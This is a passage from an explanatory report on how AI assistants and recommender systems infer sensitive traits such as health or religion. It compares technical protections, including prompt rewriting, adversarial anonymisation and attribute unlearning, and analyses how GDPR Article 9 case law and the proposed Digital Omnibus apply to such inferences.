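Several measures could keep the woman who asks for low-sugar dinners from being labelled diabetic. She could reword her questions before sending them, or the service could remove health information from what its recommender learns, keep it out of the assistant's memory, or stop the assistant from using it in answers and messages. Each measure protects her only from those who receive the data after it is applied. Rewording a question can hide her illness from the service itself, but leaving the illness out of a message to a hotel hides it only from the hotel.

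### Rewording a prompt before sending it

Dash and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's saved memories, also built a tool that makes prompts less personal. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They had GPT-4o rewrite thousands of real prompts. They then used examples from five users to teach three open-weights models to do the same, either by training them further or by including ten examples in their instructions.

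The researchers report, based on about 36 prompts, that over 94% of the rewritten prompts prevented attribution to the user. GPT-4o compared each original with its rewrite and picked the one that attributed less to the user's own actions. It picked the rewrite 94.4% of the time for the models with further training and 100% for the others. Two of the researchers made the same comparison and mostly agreed.

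The test shows only that the rewrites reveal less than the originals. No one tested whether a model could still infer the trait from the rewrites. Someone who asks how to quit cannabis may well use it, even if the question leaves out the word "I", and a second and third such question would make this more likely. The rewrites stayed useful in most cases, as the researchers judged that 87% to 91% of them still got a suitable answer. But the rewriting models have 20 to 32 billion parameters, too many for most phones, and running them on another company's server would show that company the original prompt.

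### Rewriting text until an attacker fails

Staab and colleagues found that ordinary redaction left many clues in Reddit comments. A stronger method alternates between two models. One infers what it can about the writer, as an attacker would, and explains its inferences, and the other rewrites the text to remove the clues behind them. The method in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* also gives the rewriting model the revealing words and the chain of reasoning an attacker would follow.

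This loop usually needs a powerful commercial model, so the user has to send the private text to a company. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that small local models tend to ruin the text instead. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do the whole job on the user's own computer. During training, it wrote eight versions of each text, and a frozen copy of the model scored them for privacy:

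$$r_p=0.7\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)+0.3\,(1-c)$$

Here $n$ is the number of attributes, out of $N$, that the copy still guessed confidently, and $c$ is its average confidence in those guesses. The final score weighted privacy and quality nine to one. Versions that fell below a minimum quality, or were under half or over twice the original length, scored −1. Training then favoured the versions that scored above the average for their group of eight.

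They tested the result on synthetic comments, using GLM-5, a much stronger model, as the attacker to infer the same eight attributes as in Staab's study. They also used GLM-5 separately to score how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1.

| Version of the text | Ordinary texts, correct inferences | Ordinary texts, meaning | Harder texts, correct inferences | Harder texts, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
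| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's redaction tool | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Loop using Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

The harder texts reveal traits through context instead of stating them. At the most private setting, these texts lost most of their meaning, but GLM-5 still inferred a third of the attributes correctly. Some of those were probably lucky guesses. Accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 50%, about chance level, while accuracy on income fell only from 52% to 46%.

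An experiment with the scoring rule shows why the test needs a stronger attacker than the one used in training. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just well enough to mislead the small training attacker. The stronger attacker, GLM-5, could still interpret many of the disguised clues. It inferred 43% of attributes correctly on the harder texts, compared with 38% when training penalised every confident guess. The disguised texts also kept more of their original content, which may explain part of the gap. A published post may still be online when better attackers become available.

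Each round of rewriting takes about 14 seconds, so five rounds take over a minute, which is tolerable for a forum post but tedious in a chat. The eight attributes didn't include health or politics, and adding them would require new training data.

### Keeping the data on the phone

In *federated learning*, each phone trains the model on its owner's history and sends the server only changes to the shared parts of the model, so the history never leaves the phone. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the resulting user embeddings still revealed gender and age. The attacker in this test had the embeddings and the traits of 20% of the users.

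On the MovieLens data, the attacker inferred gender from the embeddings of three federated recommenders with a balanced accuracy of 70% to 72%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average share of each category that a classifier gets right, so blind guessing between two categories scores 50%. The embeddings encoded gender even though the ratings stayed on the phones. An outsider would first have to obtain the embeddings, which in these systems normally stay on the phones too. The app itself could infer an illness on the phone and show an advert for a drug there without any leak.

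### Removing a trait from a recommender

A company can't remove gender from a model by deleting records and retraining if it never recorded gender. It would have to delete the film ratings that correlate with gender, but its recommendations depend on those ratings. Researchers therefore change the model's embeddings.

*Adversarial training* does this while the recommender is learning. A classifier $C$ tries to read the trait from each embedding, and the recommender $R$ tries to make it fail while still predicting what users will choose:

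$$\min_R\max_C\;L_{\text{rec}}(R)-\lambda L_{\text{trait}}(R,C)$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommender's prediction error and $L_{\text{trait}}$ is the classifier's. Each training step adjusts the classifier to reduce $L_{\text{trait}}$ and the embeddings to increase it. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to hiding the trait, which usually makes the recommendations worse. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can be unstable because the classifier and the embeddings keep reacting to each other.

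Removal after training starts from finished embeddings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, group users by the trait and move their embeddings until the groups overlap, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_i,P^*)+\alpha\,\ell_r$$

$P_i$ is the distribution of embeddings in the $i$-th of $T$ groups, and $P^*$ is a blend of all the groups' distributions. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The penalty $\ell_r$ grows when the order of a user's top 20 items changes.

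They then trained an attacker on 80% of the users and tested it on the rest. These are its balanced accuracies for one of the two recommenders they tried:

| Trait | Blind guessing | Before | After adversarial training | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (films) | 50.0% | 76.0% | 55.5% | 50.4% |
| Age, three bands (films) | 33.3% | 60.6% | 37.1% | 33.3% |
| Country, eight groups (music) | 12.5% | 42.6% | 14.3% | 12.5% |

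They measured recommendation quality by NDCG@10, which is higher when an item the user chose appears near the top of a list of ten. Across all their tests, this score fell by an average of 6.3% with adversarial training and 1.9% with removal. Removal was also faster. For age in the film data, it took 73 seconds, while adversarial training took 21 minutes.

Chen and colleagues repeated the gender attack with other classifiers, including decision trees, XGBoost and deeper neural networks. They all scored at most 52% after removal and between 53% and 57% after adversarial training.

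These are good results, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the trait is gone from the embeddings. The method tries to keep each user's recommendations the same, and the system computes those recommendations from the embeddings. If men and women still get different lists, the embeddings must still contain information about gender, even if none of these classifiers found it. A tougher test would generate every user's list from the cleaned embeddings and train a classifier to predict gender from the lists.

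Removing one trait can also leave others readable, or bring back one that the company removed earlier. To address this, Yu and colleagues make a separate cleaned copy of the embeddings for each trait, then average the copies with weights chosen to hide all the traits at once. On average, this cut the attacker's balanced accuracy by 24% of its original value and NDCG@10 by 3.4%. Results varied widely, and in one recommender the average score for gender and age fell only from 72% to 56%, where blind guessing would score at most 50%. Adversarial training lowered recommendation quality by 30% in this comparison, far more than the 6.3% above, so the loss of quality depends heavily on the recommender and the implementation.

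Feng and colleagues argue that removal after training harms recommendations because it can't use the original training data. Their method moves the groups towards a common centre during training and recalculates the centre only at intervals to keep training stable.

Adversarial training can create a new leak when it runs on phones. Each phone trains a gender classifier on its owner's true gender and sends the resulting changes to the server. In the classifier's last layer, the change for category $i$ is proportional to $\hat y_i-y_i$, where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the true category and 0 for any other. This difference is negative only for the true category, so the server can often work out the owner's gender. Using data with equal numbers of men and women, Li and colleagues recovered gender this way from one recommender with up to 90% accuracy. Adding randomness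 to the classifier reduced this to 58%. The 90% figure is for an attack on adversarial training, not on ordinary federated learning.

Chaochao Chen of Zhejiang University co-wrote all four of these papers on recommenders, so tests by an unconnected group would be useful. The published scores cover gender, age, country, occupation and two anonymised features from a video app. Religion or sexuality may be easier or harder to remove than these traits.

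### Keeping a trait out of memory

Companies that make AI assistants mostly rely on rules about what the model may save. Dash and colleagues cite a leaked copy of GPT-5's instructions, which barred it from storing sensitive data such as race, religion or health unless the user asked. The model therefore had to recognise sensitive information each time, and the memories Dash and colleagues collected suggest that ChatGPT often failed to. Even a model that followed the rule could save a weekly order of glucose tablets, which may suggest diabetes but isn't a diagnosis.

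Another approach is to store exact private values separately from the memories the assistant searches. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) describes a system called SP-Mem that does this. The searchable memory might record that the user has a dietary requirement, while "type 1 diabetes" is kept in a separate store. The system restores the exact value only when the task needs it and the user has authorised it. This works better than a ban on storage for requests such as recipes, but it relies on the system to judge what the task needs. The searchable memory can also reveal the trait if it keeps too much detail.

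Memories can also be divided by area of life, such as work, health and family. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites an earlier test, PersistBench, which found a median failure rate of 53% at keeping memories from one area from influencing answers in another. The 2026 paper tests whether regrouping the same memories reduces these leaks, which it says nobody had examined before. Separation should work best when requests stay within one area. Planning meals for a work trip involves both work and health, so the assistant would need access to both sets of memories.

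User controls let users decide for themselves what is sensitive. Someone who considers their divorce more private than their allergy can delete the stored entry about the divorce and keep the one about the allergy. But users must first notice the entry, and deleting it does not limit what the model can infer from the current conversation.

### Limiting what an answer uses

Instructions not to overshare are better at stopping models from naming a trait than from hinting at it, and steering activations towards "no information" failed to remove stereotypes. A simpler measure is for the assistant to ask before it acts on a guess. If it asked whether the low-sugar recipes were for someone with diabetes, the woman could correct a wrong guess in a few seconds by saying that she was cooking for her father. Asking would be a poor choice on a screen she shares with other people, because the question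 reveals the guess.

### Limiting what other people receive

A service can also run the attacker-and-rewriter loop on outgoing messages. Before an assistant emails a hotel, a second model could try to infer the user's traits from the draft, and the assistant could then remove any revealing details the hotel doesn't need.

Cecconello and colleagues tested decoy playlists for music streaming. When an outsider requests a user's public playlists, the streaming service would return the real ones mixed with unlabelled decoys. Their algorithm temporarily adds each candidate playlist to the user's profile and keeps the one that misleads an attacker most. It then adjusts the numbers describing that playlist to mislead the attacker further.

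Across ten attributes, one decoy lowered the attacker's F1 score by an average of 0.10, two decoys by 0.11 and four by 0.12. For drinking alcohol, one decoy reduced the score from 0.59 to 0.44, still above the 0.31 that the researchers report for a random classifier. Adding random noise to the playlists' features, such as tempo and danceability, or deleting them barely affected the attack.

The decoys had a large advantage in the test, because the algorithm was given both the attacker's exact model and the user's true trait. A real service wouldn't have the model, and often wouldn't know the trait. The attacker also couldn't retrain on profiles containing decoys. Since the algorithm picks decoys that point away from the true trait, a retrained attacker might learn to treat them as evidence for it. For example, if men's profiles keep gaining playlists popular with women, such a playlist in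 an otherwise male-looking profile could suggest that the user is a man. Decoys are most useful to people who want to keep some playlists public. Making all playlists private stops this attacker completely, though Spotify can still analyse them.

### Traits nobody thought to list

Almost all these measures require a list of traits to hide. A recommender with gender information removed may still reveal pregnancy, and a memory rule that covers religion may miss membership of a support group. Noise doesn't require a list, but in the comparison by Yu and colleagues it cut recommendation quality by 48% and the attacker's balanced accuracy by only 13%. Collecting less data, keeping it for less time and sharing it with fewer companies also protect unlisted traits.

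A tester can estimate how well a measure handles unlisted traits by deliberately leaving one off the list. With MovieLens, the tester could remove gender and age from the embeddings and then train an attacker to predict occupation. If occupation is as easy to predict as before, the measure probably won't protect other unlisted traits either. For text, the tester could let the attacker name any private trait it finds, instead of asking only about the listed ones.

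### When people want the system to know

Hiding a trait can do harm. Some common painkillers can damage the kidneys, so if a tool removes any mention of a user's kidney disease from a question about which painkiller to take, the answer becomes less safe. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes hiding only what the request doesn't need, so a rewrite could drop the user's employer and keep the disease. The service would then learn about the disease, as the user intended. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) argues that no single strategy suits every text, and that choosing one means weighing the risk of exposure against the text's purpose.

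For an assistant, the best compromise is probably to let users state a condition and say what it may be used for, while keeping guesses about conditions out of memory. A user who says they have coeliac disease gets safe recipes, and a user who once asked about gluten for a friend isn't recorded as having the disease. This takes more effort from users, and some will never open the settings. If the assistant saves nothing sensitive by default, those users will sometimes get worse answers, but they can fix that by mentioning the condition again. They can't take back a disclosure.

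Fairness checks raise a harder problem because someone has to know which users are Muslim to find out whether a recommender offers them worse jobs. The removal method of Chen and colleagues also requires this information, since it moves embeddings according to each user's known label. A company would have to collect users' religion to remove it from the embeddings, and the method would do nothing for users who declined to answer.

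Average quality scores also do not show which users get worse recommendations because of the protection. An average fall of 1.9% could mean slightly worse recommendations for everyone, or a 19% fall for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. People whose religion strongly shapes what they watch could easily be in that tenth. Checking this also requires labels, but only for a sample of users who agree to provide them. A separate team could hold the labels, report only group averages and delete them after the test. This would make it easier to meet the legal duty to collect no more data than necessary.

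## Deciding whether the GDPR treats an inference as sensitive data

A company that guesses a user has diabetes needs a legal ground to store or use the guess. For ordinary personal data, the ground can be the company's own legitimate interests. For special category data, Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing unless one of ten exceptions applies, and a recommender or an assistant usually has to get the user's explicit consent. Three questions, in this order, decide which rule applies:

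1. Is the guess personal data?
2. Does it reveal a trait that Article 9 lists?
3. Does it matter if the guess is wrong, or if nobody meant to make it?

### Is the guess personal data?

Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A guess about a known user, such as "probably diabetic", is an assessment of that person and meets this definition. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam paper were the trainee's personal data, because "any information" includes opinions and assessments.

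It is less clear whether the GDPR covers user embeddings that a company shares without names. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court accepted that coded records can be personal data for an organisation that can link them to people, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to do so. A streaming service can link its embeddings to accounts, so they are personal data for the service. If an outside firm receives only the embeddings, the GDPR might not cover its use of them, unless it can match them to people some other way.

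### Does it reveal a listed trait?

Article 9 covers data "revealing" a person's politics, race or ethnicity, membership of a trade union, or beliefs about religion or philosophy. It also covers data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. Gender, age and income aren't on the list, so most of the attributes researchers have tested in recommenders are ordinary personal data.

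The Court dealt with indirect evidence of a listed trait in case C-184/20, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (CJEU, 2022). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The Court ruled that publishing a partner's name is processing of special category data, because a reader can deduce from it the sexual orientation of the person who declared it. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the test covers any data that can reveal a sensitive trait through an intellectual operation such as comparison or deduction.

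The Court could have read Article 9 more narrowly. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* points out that names such as Max and Alex don't themselves concern anyone's orientation, so "concerning" might require a closer link than "revealing" does. But as the law firm Wiggin explains, protection would then depend on the type of sensitive data. Someone's religion would be better protected from inference than their health, and the Court thought this inconsistent with the rest of the GDPR.

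A partner's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, so the Lithuanian case didn't settle how weak the evidence can be. The Court considered weaker evidence in October 2024, in case C-21/23, *Lindenapotheke*. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a rival sued him, arguing that he needed his customers' explicit consent because their orders contained health data. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court, advised that the orders revealed too little about the customer to count as health data, because the medicines didn't require a prescription and customers might have been buying them for somebody else.

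The Court disagreed. An order links an identifiable person to a medicine and its uses, and it is enough that the medicine is for the customer with a certain degree of probability. (The Court also ruled that EU countries can let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR.)

This ruling makes Article 9 much more likely to apply to the woman with the low-sugar recipes. The possibility that a customer was buying for a sick relative didn't help the pharmacist, so the company can no longer rely only on the chance that she is cooking for her father. The case for applying Article 9 is still weaker for her than for his customers, because medicines have stated medical uses and most people who want a low-sugar dinner aren't ill. The Court gave no figure for how probable the inference must be.

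### Does it matter if the guess is wrong or unintended?

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) arose after Germany's competition authority barred Meta from requiring Facebook users to let it combine their accounts with data about their visits to other websites and apps. Some of those sites were for gay dating, political parties or health. A visitor might be a journalist or have clicked by mistake, and Meta said it wasn't looking for sensitive traits. The Court said that data can count as sensitive even if what it reveals about the person is wrong and the company didn't intend to collect sensitive information.

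The Court ruled that collecting data on these visits and linking it to an account counts as processing special category data if it can reveal a sensitive trait. This holds whether or not the information is correct, whatever the company was trying to find out, and even if the trait belongs to someone other than the user. So if the father in the example is identifiable, a company could be wrong about the woman's health and still be processing data about his health.

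The judgment also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, a single sensitive item puts the whole set under Article 9. That would cover most chat histories, since people usually mention an illness somewhere in hundreds of messages.

Under the ruling, national courts must still check whether the data in question allow somebody to learn a listed trait, so a company can argue that a particular record reveals no such trait.

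### A trait the user has mentioned in public

Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems tested it in case C-446/21, *Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* (2024). His Facebook profile didn't mention his sexual orientation, but he regularly saw adverts aimed at gay people, which Facebook had chosen by analysing interests. At a later public panel discussion, he mentioned that he was gay while criticising this kind of processing.

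The EU Court of Justice accepted that Maximilian Schrems might have made his sexual orientation public by talking about it, and left the Austrian courts to decide whether he had. Even if he had, that would not allow Meta to collect other data about his orientation from outside websites and apps and analyse it for personalised adverts. The Court also ruled that the duty to limit data to what is necessary prevents a social network from using all the data it holds on a person for adverts without a time limit or any distinction between types of data.

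The second ruling also applies to ordinary personal data, so it would constrain an advertising profile even if a court found nothing sensitive in the profile. The judgment doesn't settle whether Facebook's analysis of interests was special category data in its own right, so on that question one has to rely on the Lithuanian and Meta cases.

### The Cologne ruling on Snapchat's chatbot

On 17 September 2026, Cologne's regional court applied these principles to Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, in *33 O 120/24* (Landgericht Köln, 2026). The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, had sued Snap Group Limited, the London company that provides Snapchat to German users. The court barred Snap from using personal data from the chats for adverts in the way its notice to users had described, unless it has a legal basis. Each breach can cost Snap up to €250,000.

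Snap first argued that it wasn't the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to process the data, because only its American parent company collected them. The court held the two companies at least jointly responsible. According to Pfitzer, a lawyer who analysed the court's reasons, the court relied on Snap's own terms of service, which claimed extensive rights over users' content and reserved the right to show personalised adverts.

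Snap also said that it processed only non-sensitive data and that the adverts in its chatbot, My AI, depended on context rather than on a profile of the user. It argued that users who told My AI about an illness against the company's advice were forcing the data on Snap, and that Article 9 shouldn't apply to data a company never wanted.

This argument has some merit, since a company that opens an unsolicited letter containing a stranger's diagnosis hasn't sought health data. But My AI greeted new users by telling them they could ask it all kinds of questions, which the court considered an encouragement to share personal information. Föhlisch's *LG Köln* reprints passages in which the court called Snap's warning non-binding advice and thought most users would never see it, since it was on a subpage of a privacy site. Snapchat also accepts users as young as 13, who are less aware of the risks.

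Snap also used the messages, by its own account, to decide whether to show an advert and which one. The court cited the Meta judgment for the rule that a company's intentions don't matter, and for the rule on mixed datasets. Because Article 9 applied, Snap could not rely on its legitimate interests.

That left explicit consent, which Snap hadn't obtained or claimed to have. The court added that pressing "Okay" on the notice before the first chat wasn't valid consent either. Because the notice covered the storage of chats, the use of location, product improvement and the risk of wrong answers as well as adverts, pressing the button showed that users wanted to use the chatbot, but not that they agreed to adverts based on what they might say about their health.

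The court then decided that the advertising would have been unlawful even if Article 9 hadn't applied, because Snap hadn't told users, when it collected their data, which legitimate interest it was pursuing.

The case was about traits that users state rather than traits that are inferred, so it affects inference mainly through the rule on mixed datasets. If a user mentions her diabetes once in a chat, Article 9 also covers her recipe requests in the same inseparable dataset, and a company can't defend using them by saying that recipes are harmless. A company that removes sensitive conversations before choosing adverts could argue that it separates the data, though its filter would probably miss traits that users only imply.

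The judgment also comes from a lower court, and it wasn't yet final when Hesse (2026) reported on it in *Landgericht Köln* on 16 October. There is no public confirmation of whether Snap appealed, so anyone who wants to rely on the judgment would need to check that first.

### How far should Article 9 reach?

The broadest reading of the Court's rulings could make almost all behavioural data sensitive. Film ratings carry a little information about many traits, so a ban on processing anything that might reveal religion or health would apply to an ordinary streaming service. The service could ask all its users for explicit consent, but people who see such requests everywhere soon stop reading them.

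Two narrower tests would avoid this. Under the first, data are sensitive only if the company uses them to infer a listed trait or to treat people differently because of it. Under the second, it depends on how likely the inference is to be right. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has combined the two, advising organisations to consider both how certain an inference is and whether they are drawing it deliberately. British courts don't have to follow rulings the Court of Justice has made since the end of 2020, so the UK can keep a narrower test than the EU.

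The table shows how I expect each approach to treat four kinds of record. Only the answer on medicine orders comes directly from a ruling.

| Record | Court of Justice | Purpose test | Likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note "has diabetes", which an assistant guessed | Sensitive | Sensitive | Depends on the evidence |
| An order for a medicine | Sensitive | Sensitive if the shop uses it to infer illness | Probably sensitive |
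| Several requests for low-sugar recipes | Arguable | Sensitive if the company uses them to infer illness | Depends on the number |
| A user embedding trained on film ratings | Arguable | Not sensitive if it serves only to predict ratings | Depends on what a classifier can read from it |

The purpose test is easier for a company to apply, because the company knows what it is trying to do. Its weakness is that a recommender can encode religion even if nobody designed it to. Under this test, if the company only wanted to predict clicks, a user whose recommendations revealed his religion to his family would have no special protection.

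The likelihood test fits the idea that weak evidence reveals little. Suppose 8% of an assistant's users have diabetes, and these users ask for low-sugar dinners three times as often as everyone else. One request raises the probability that a user has diabetes to 21%, and three would raise it to 70% if each were independent evidence. A regulator could set a threshold between these two probabilities.

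But any threshold would produce odd results. In the illustration based on the Facebook Likes study, a test that required more than even odds would protect only the men on the short, mostly correct list, although a hostile employer could use the long one too. A threshold would also benefit companies that don't check what their systems infer, since a company that had never tested its embeddings for religion could say it had no reason to think they revealed it. Both objections seem to me stronger than the complaint that the Court's reading is inconvenient, though they don't show that that reading is workable.

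The law professor Daniel Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that if a company can infer sensitive traits from almost anything, a separate legal category of sensitive data makes no sense, and that the law should instead regulate uses of data according to the harm and risk they create. The list in Article 9 also leaves out financial distress, which can do a person as much damage as many illnesses if a landlord or lender finds out.

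Solove is right that the harm depends on how the data is used. But a rule based on harm requires someone to predict it, and that will usually be, at first, the company that wants to use the data. A fixed list of sensitive data gives users and courts something to enforce before anyone is harmed. The GDPR uses both approaches, since it also makes companies assess the risks of processing data that isn't on the list.

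The Court may later narrow its reading. National courts could use its requirement that the data must actually be capable of revealing a trait to exclude a single recipe request or an unrevealing film rating. Until the Court clarifies this, a cautious company in the EU would treat every stored guess about a listed trait, and every advertising segment built on one, as special category data. It would do the same for free-text chats and for signals that come close to stating the trait, such as visits to a gay dating site. The status of ratings and embeddings is less clear, and a company has a much stronger argument that they fall outside the category if it has tested them and found no sign that they reveal a listed trait.

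### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. A draft that leaked earlier that month would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. That would have reversed the Lithuanian ruling and removed most inferences from the article. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal, which therefore leaves the Court's reading of "revealing" and "concerning" in place.

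It would still have affected inferences in several other ways:

- **Personal data (Article 4).** Information would not be personal data for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person.
- **Sensitive data in AI (Article 9).** A new exception would cover special category data in the development and operation of AI systems. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs.
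- **Access to one's own data (Articles 12 and 15).** As Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains, companies could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes unrelated to data protection.
- **Automated decisions (Article 22).** A company could rely on a contract with the user to justify a fully automated decision even if a human could have made it.

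The change to Article 4 could matter more for inference than any change to Article 9, because Article 9 applies only to personal data. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Robin Berjon warns that the Article 4 change would put large categories of advertising data formally outside the GDPR, while data brokers could keep exploiting them.

The AI exception suits a developer whose training data happen to contain some diagnoses, but it looks less useful to companies that want to personalise. An assistant that infers diabetes to change its meal plans uses the trait to produce outputs, which the Commission's safeguard was meant to prevent. The limit on access requests could hurt independent audits, since Dash and colleagues got their ChatGPT histories from people who had used the right of access for research.

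The Commission's proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. The Council's first compromise draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026), dates from 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the new definition of personal data and the changes to Article 22. Business federations from 11 countries, writing as B9+ (2026), complained in March that dropping the definition would undermine one of the package's main simplifications. In the same month, Latvia objected to the exception for AI because the GDPR is supposed to apply the same rules to every technology, according to comments collected in *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (Council of the EU, 2026).

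The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the proposed new definition. The Council's text would allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards, and to verify people's identity biometrically. White mentions no special rule for inferred data and no change to Article 22.

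Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the position would also let companies train AI on ordinary personal data on the ground of legitimate interests, though people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, had already attacked a leaked draft from the Irish presidency for putting AI companies' profits above Europeans' fundamental rights.

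Parliament has moved more slowly. Its negotiators presented a first draft report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft that would strengthen privacy protections and drop some measures meant to make compliance easier. Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores each political group on privacy.

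In October, Rudl expected Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, after which it could begin negotiating with the Council. That date may slip. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament had paused its talks over a split in its largest group, the European People's Party. The federation is lobbying for changes to the package, and no other source has confirmed the pause.

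## Meeting the GDPR's duties on profiling

Suppose a small company in the EU runs a meal-planning assistant. It rents a language model from an AI provider, saves users' recipe requests, and lets the model store notes about each user. After one woman requests low-sugar dinners for a few weeks, the model writes "User probably has diabetes". The planner uses the note to leave out desserts, and the company would also like to use it to sell adverts. On the Court of Justice's reading, the note is special category data whether or not it is correct. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets out the company's duties, most of which require it to produce something an authority could ask to see.

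### Who is responsible, and for what purpose

The company is the controller because it chose to keep a memory and to personalise meals. The AI provider is a *processor*, a firm that handles data on the controller's behalf, as long as it follows the company's documented instructions. If it uses the chats to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. An advertising firm that helps decide what to do with the diabetes label is a joint controller, and users can enforce their rights against either the company or the advertising firm.

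The company needs a list of every organisation that receives the data, with each one's role. It also needs a contract with each processor and a written arrangement with each joint controller. A firm that decides how to use the data is a controller whatever its label in the contract, though people often mistakenly assume that the contract settles the roles.

The company must also state each purpose precisely enough for someone to check whether a particular use falls within it. "Suggest meals that suit the diet you have told us about" is precise enough, but "Personalise your experience" could cover almost anything. Advertising is a separate purpose, so the company can't collect recipes for meal plans and then quietly start using them for adverts. It should list the purposes in its record of processing, along with the types of data, the recipients and, where possible, the deletion dates.

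### A legal basis and explicit consent

For ordinary data, the company needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. It can process a recipe request because it can't provide the agreed meal plan without it. For the diabetes note, it needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and one of the exceptions in Article 9(2). Article 9(2) has no exception for contracts, so the meal plan agreement alone doesn't allow the company to process the note.

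A meal planner is left with explicit consent, because most of the other exceptions clearly don't fit it. The one for medical care requires a professional bound by secrecy. The one for protecting someone's life applies only if the person can't consent. The one for data the user has made public doesn't cover an illness mentioned in a private chat.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. "Explicit" means that the user has to state her agreement, so the company can't read it into her continuing to ask for recipes. The company must be able to prove that she agreed, keep the request separate from other matters, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. It could ask two questions, with neither answer selected in advance:

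- May we use your recipe requests to guess whether you have a health condition, such as diabetes, and adapt your meal plans to it?
- May we also use that guess to choose adverts for you?

Someone who answers no to both should still get the planner. If the company refuses to serve her unless she agrees to something the service doesn't need, her consent probably isn't freely given.

The company has to ask every user for consent before the system starts guessing. If it asks only the users it suspects of having diabetes, it has already made the guess without consent, and the question reveals the guess. In a simpler design, users state any condition they want the planner to consider, and the model saves no guesses.

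The woman also can't consent for her father. If she says that he has diabetes and the recipes are for him, the company would need his explicit consent to note his illness, and it has no practical way to get it. A note that she wants low-sugar recipes is just as useful to the planner and doesn't mention anyone's illness.

### What users can find out and change

Article 13 requires the company to inform users when it collects data from them. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a supermarket's loyalty scheme, and allows up to a month to inform them. Inferred data fits neither article well, since nobody supplied it, so the safe course is to satisfy both. Only Article 14 requires a list of the categories of data, and that list should include inferences such as "health conditions we infer from your recipes", which users are least likely to expect.

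Under the right of access in Article 15, the woman can ask for a copy of her data, and the company normally has a month to provide it. The copy should include the diabetes note, any score behind it and any advertising label, and the company must also tell her who has received them. Companies can miss these items if they build their export tool around the narrower right to portability in Article 20, which covers only data the user provided.

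Suppose she reads the note and replies that she was cooking for her father. Article 16 gives her the right to have the note corrected. Article 17 gives her the right to have it erased on several grounds, including that she has withdrawn her consent and the company has no other legal basis. The company must also tell every recipient of the note about the change unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The likely failure is that the company deletes the note but keeps the recipe requests, and a week later the model writes the same note again. To prevent this, the company needs a setting that stops the model from making health inferences about her, and a test that the note stays deleted.

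Article 21 gives her a right to object. If she objects to direct marketing, the company must stop both the adverts and the profiling behind them. If she objects to processing that relies on legitimate interests, the company may continue only if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. If the company relies on consent, she can withdraw it. The company must tell her about the right to object clearly, and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with her.

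### Keeping less and assessing the risk first

Article 5 limits the personal data the company can process to what each purpose needs, and limits how long the company can keep it. The company should have a deletion schedule with a reason for each retention period. Keeping data for as long as the account is open is common, but it is hard to justify for a recipe request from three years ago.

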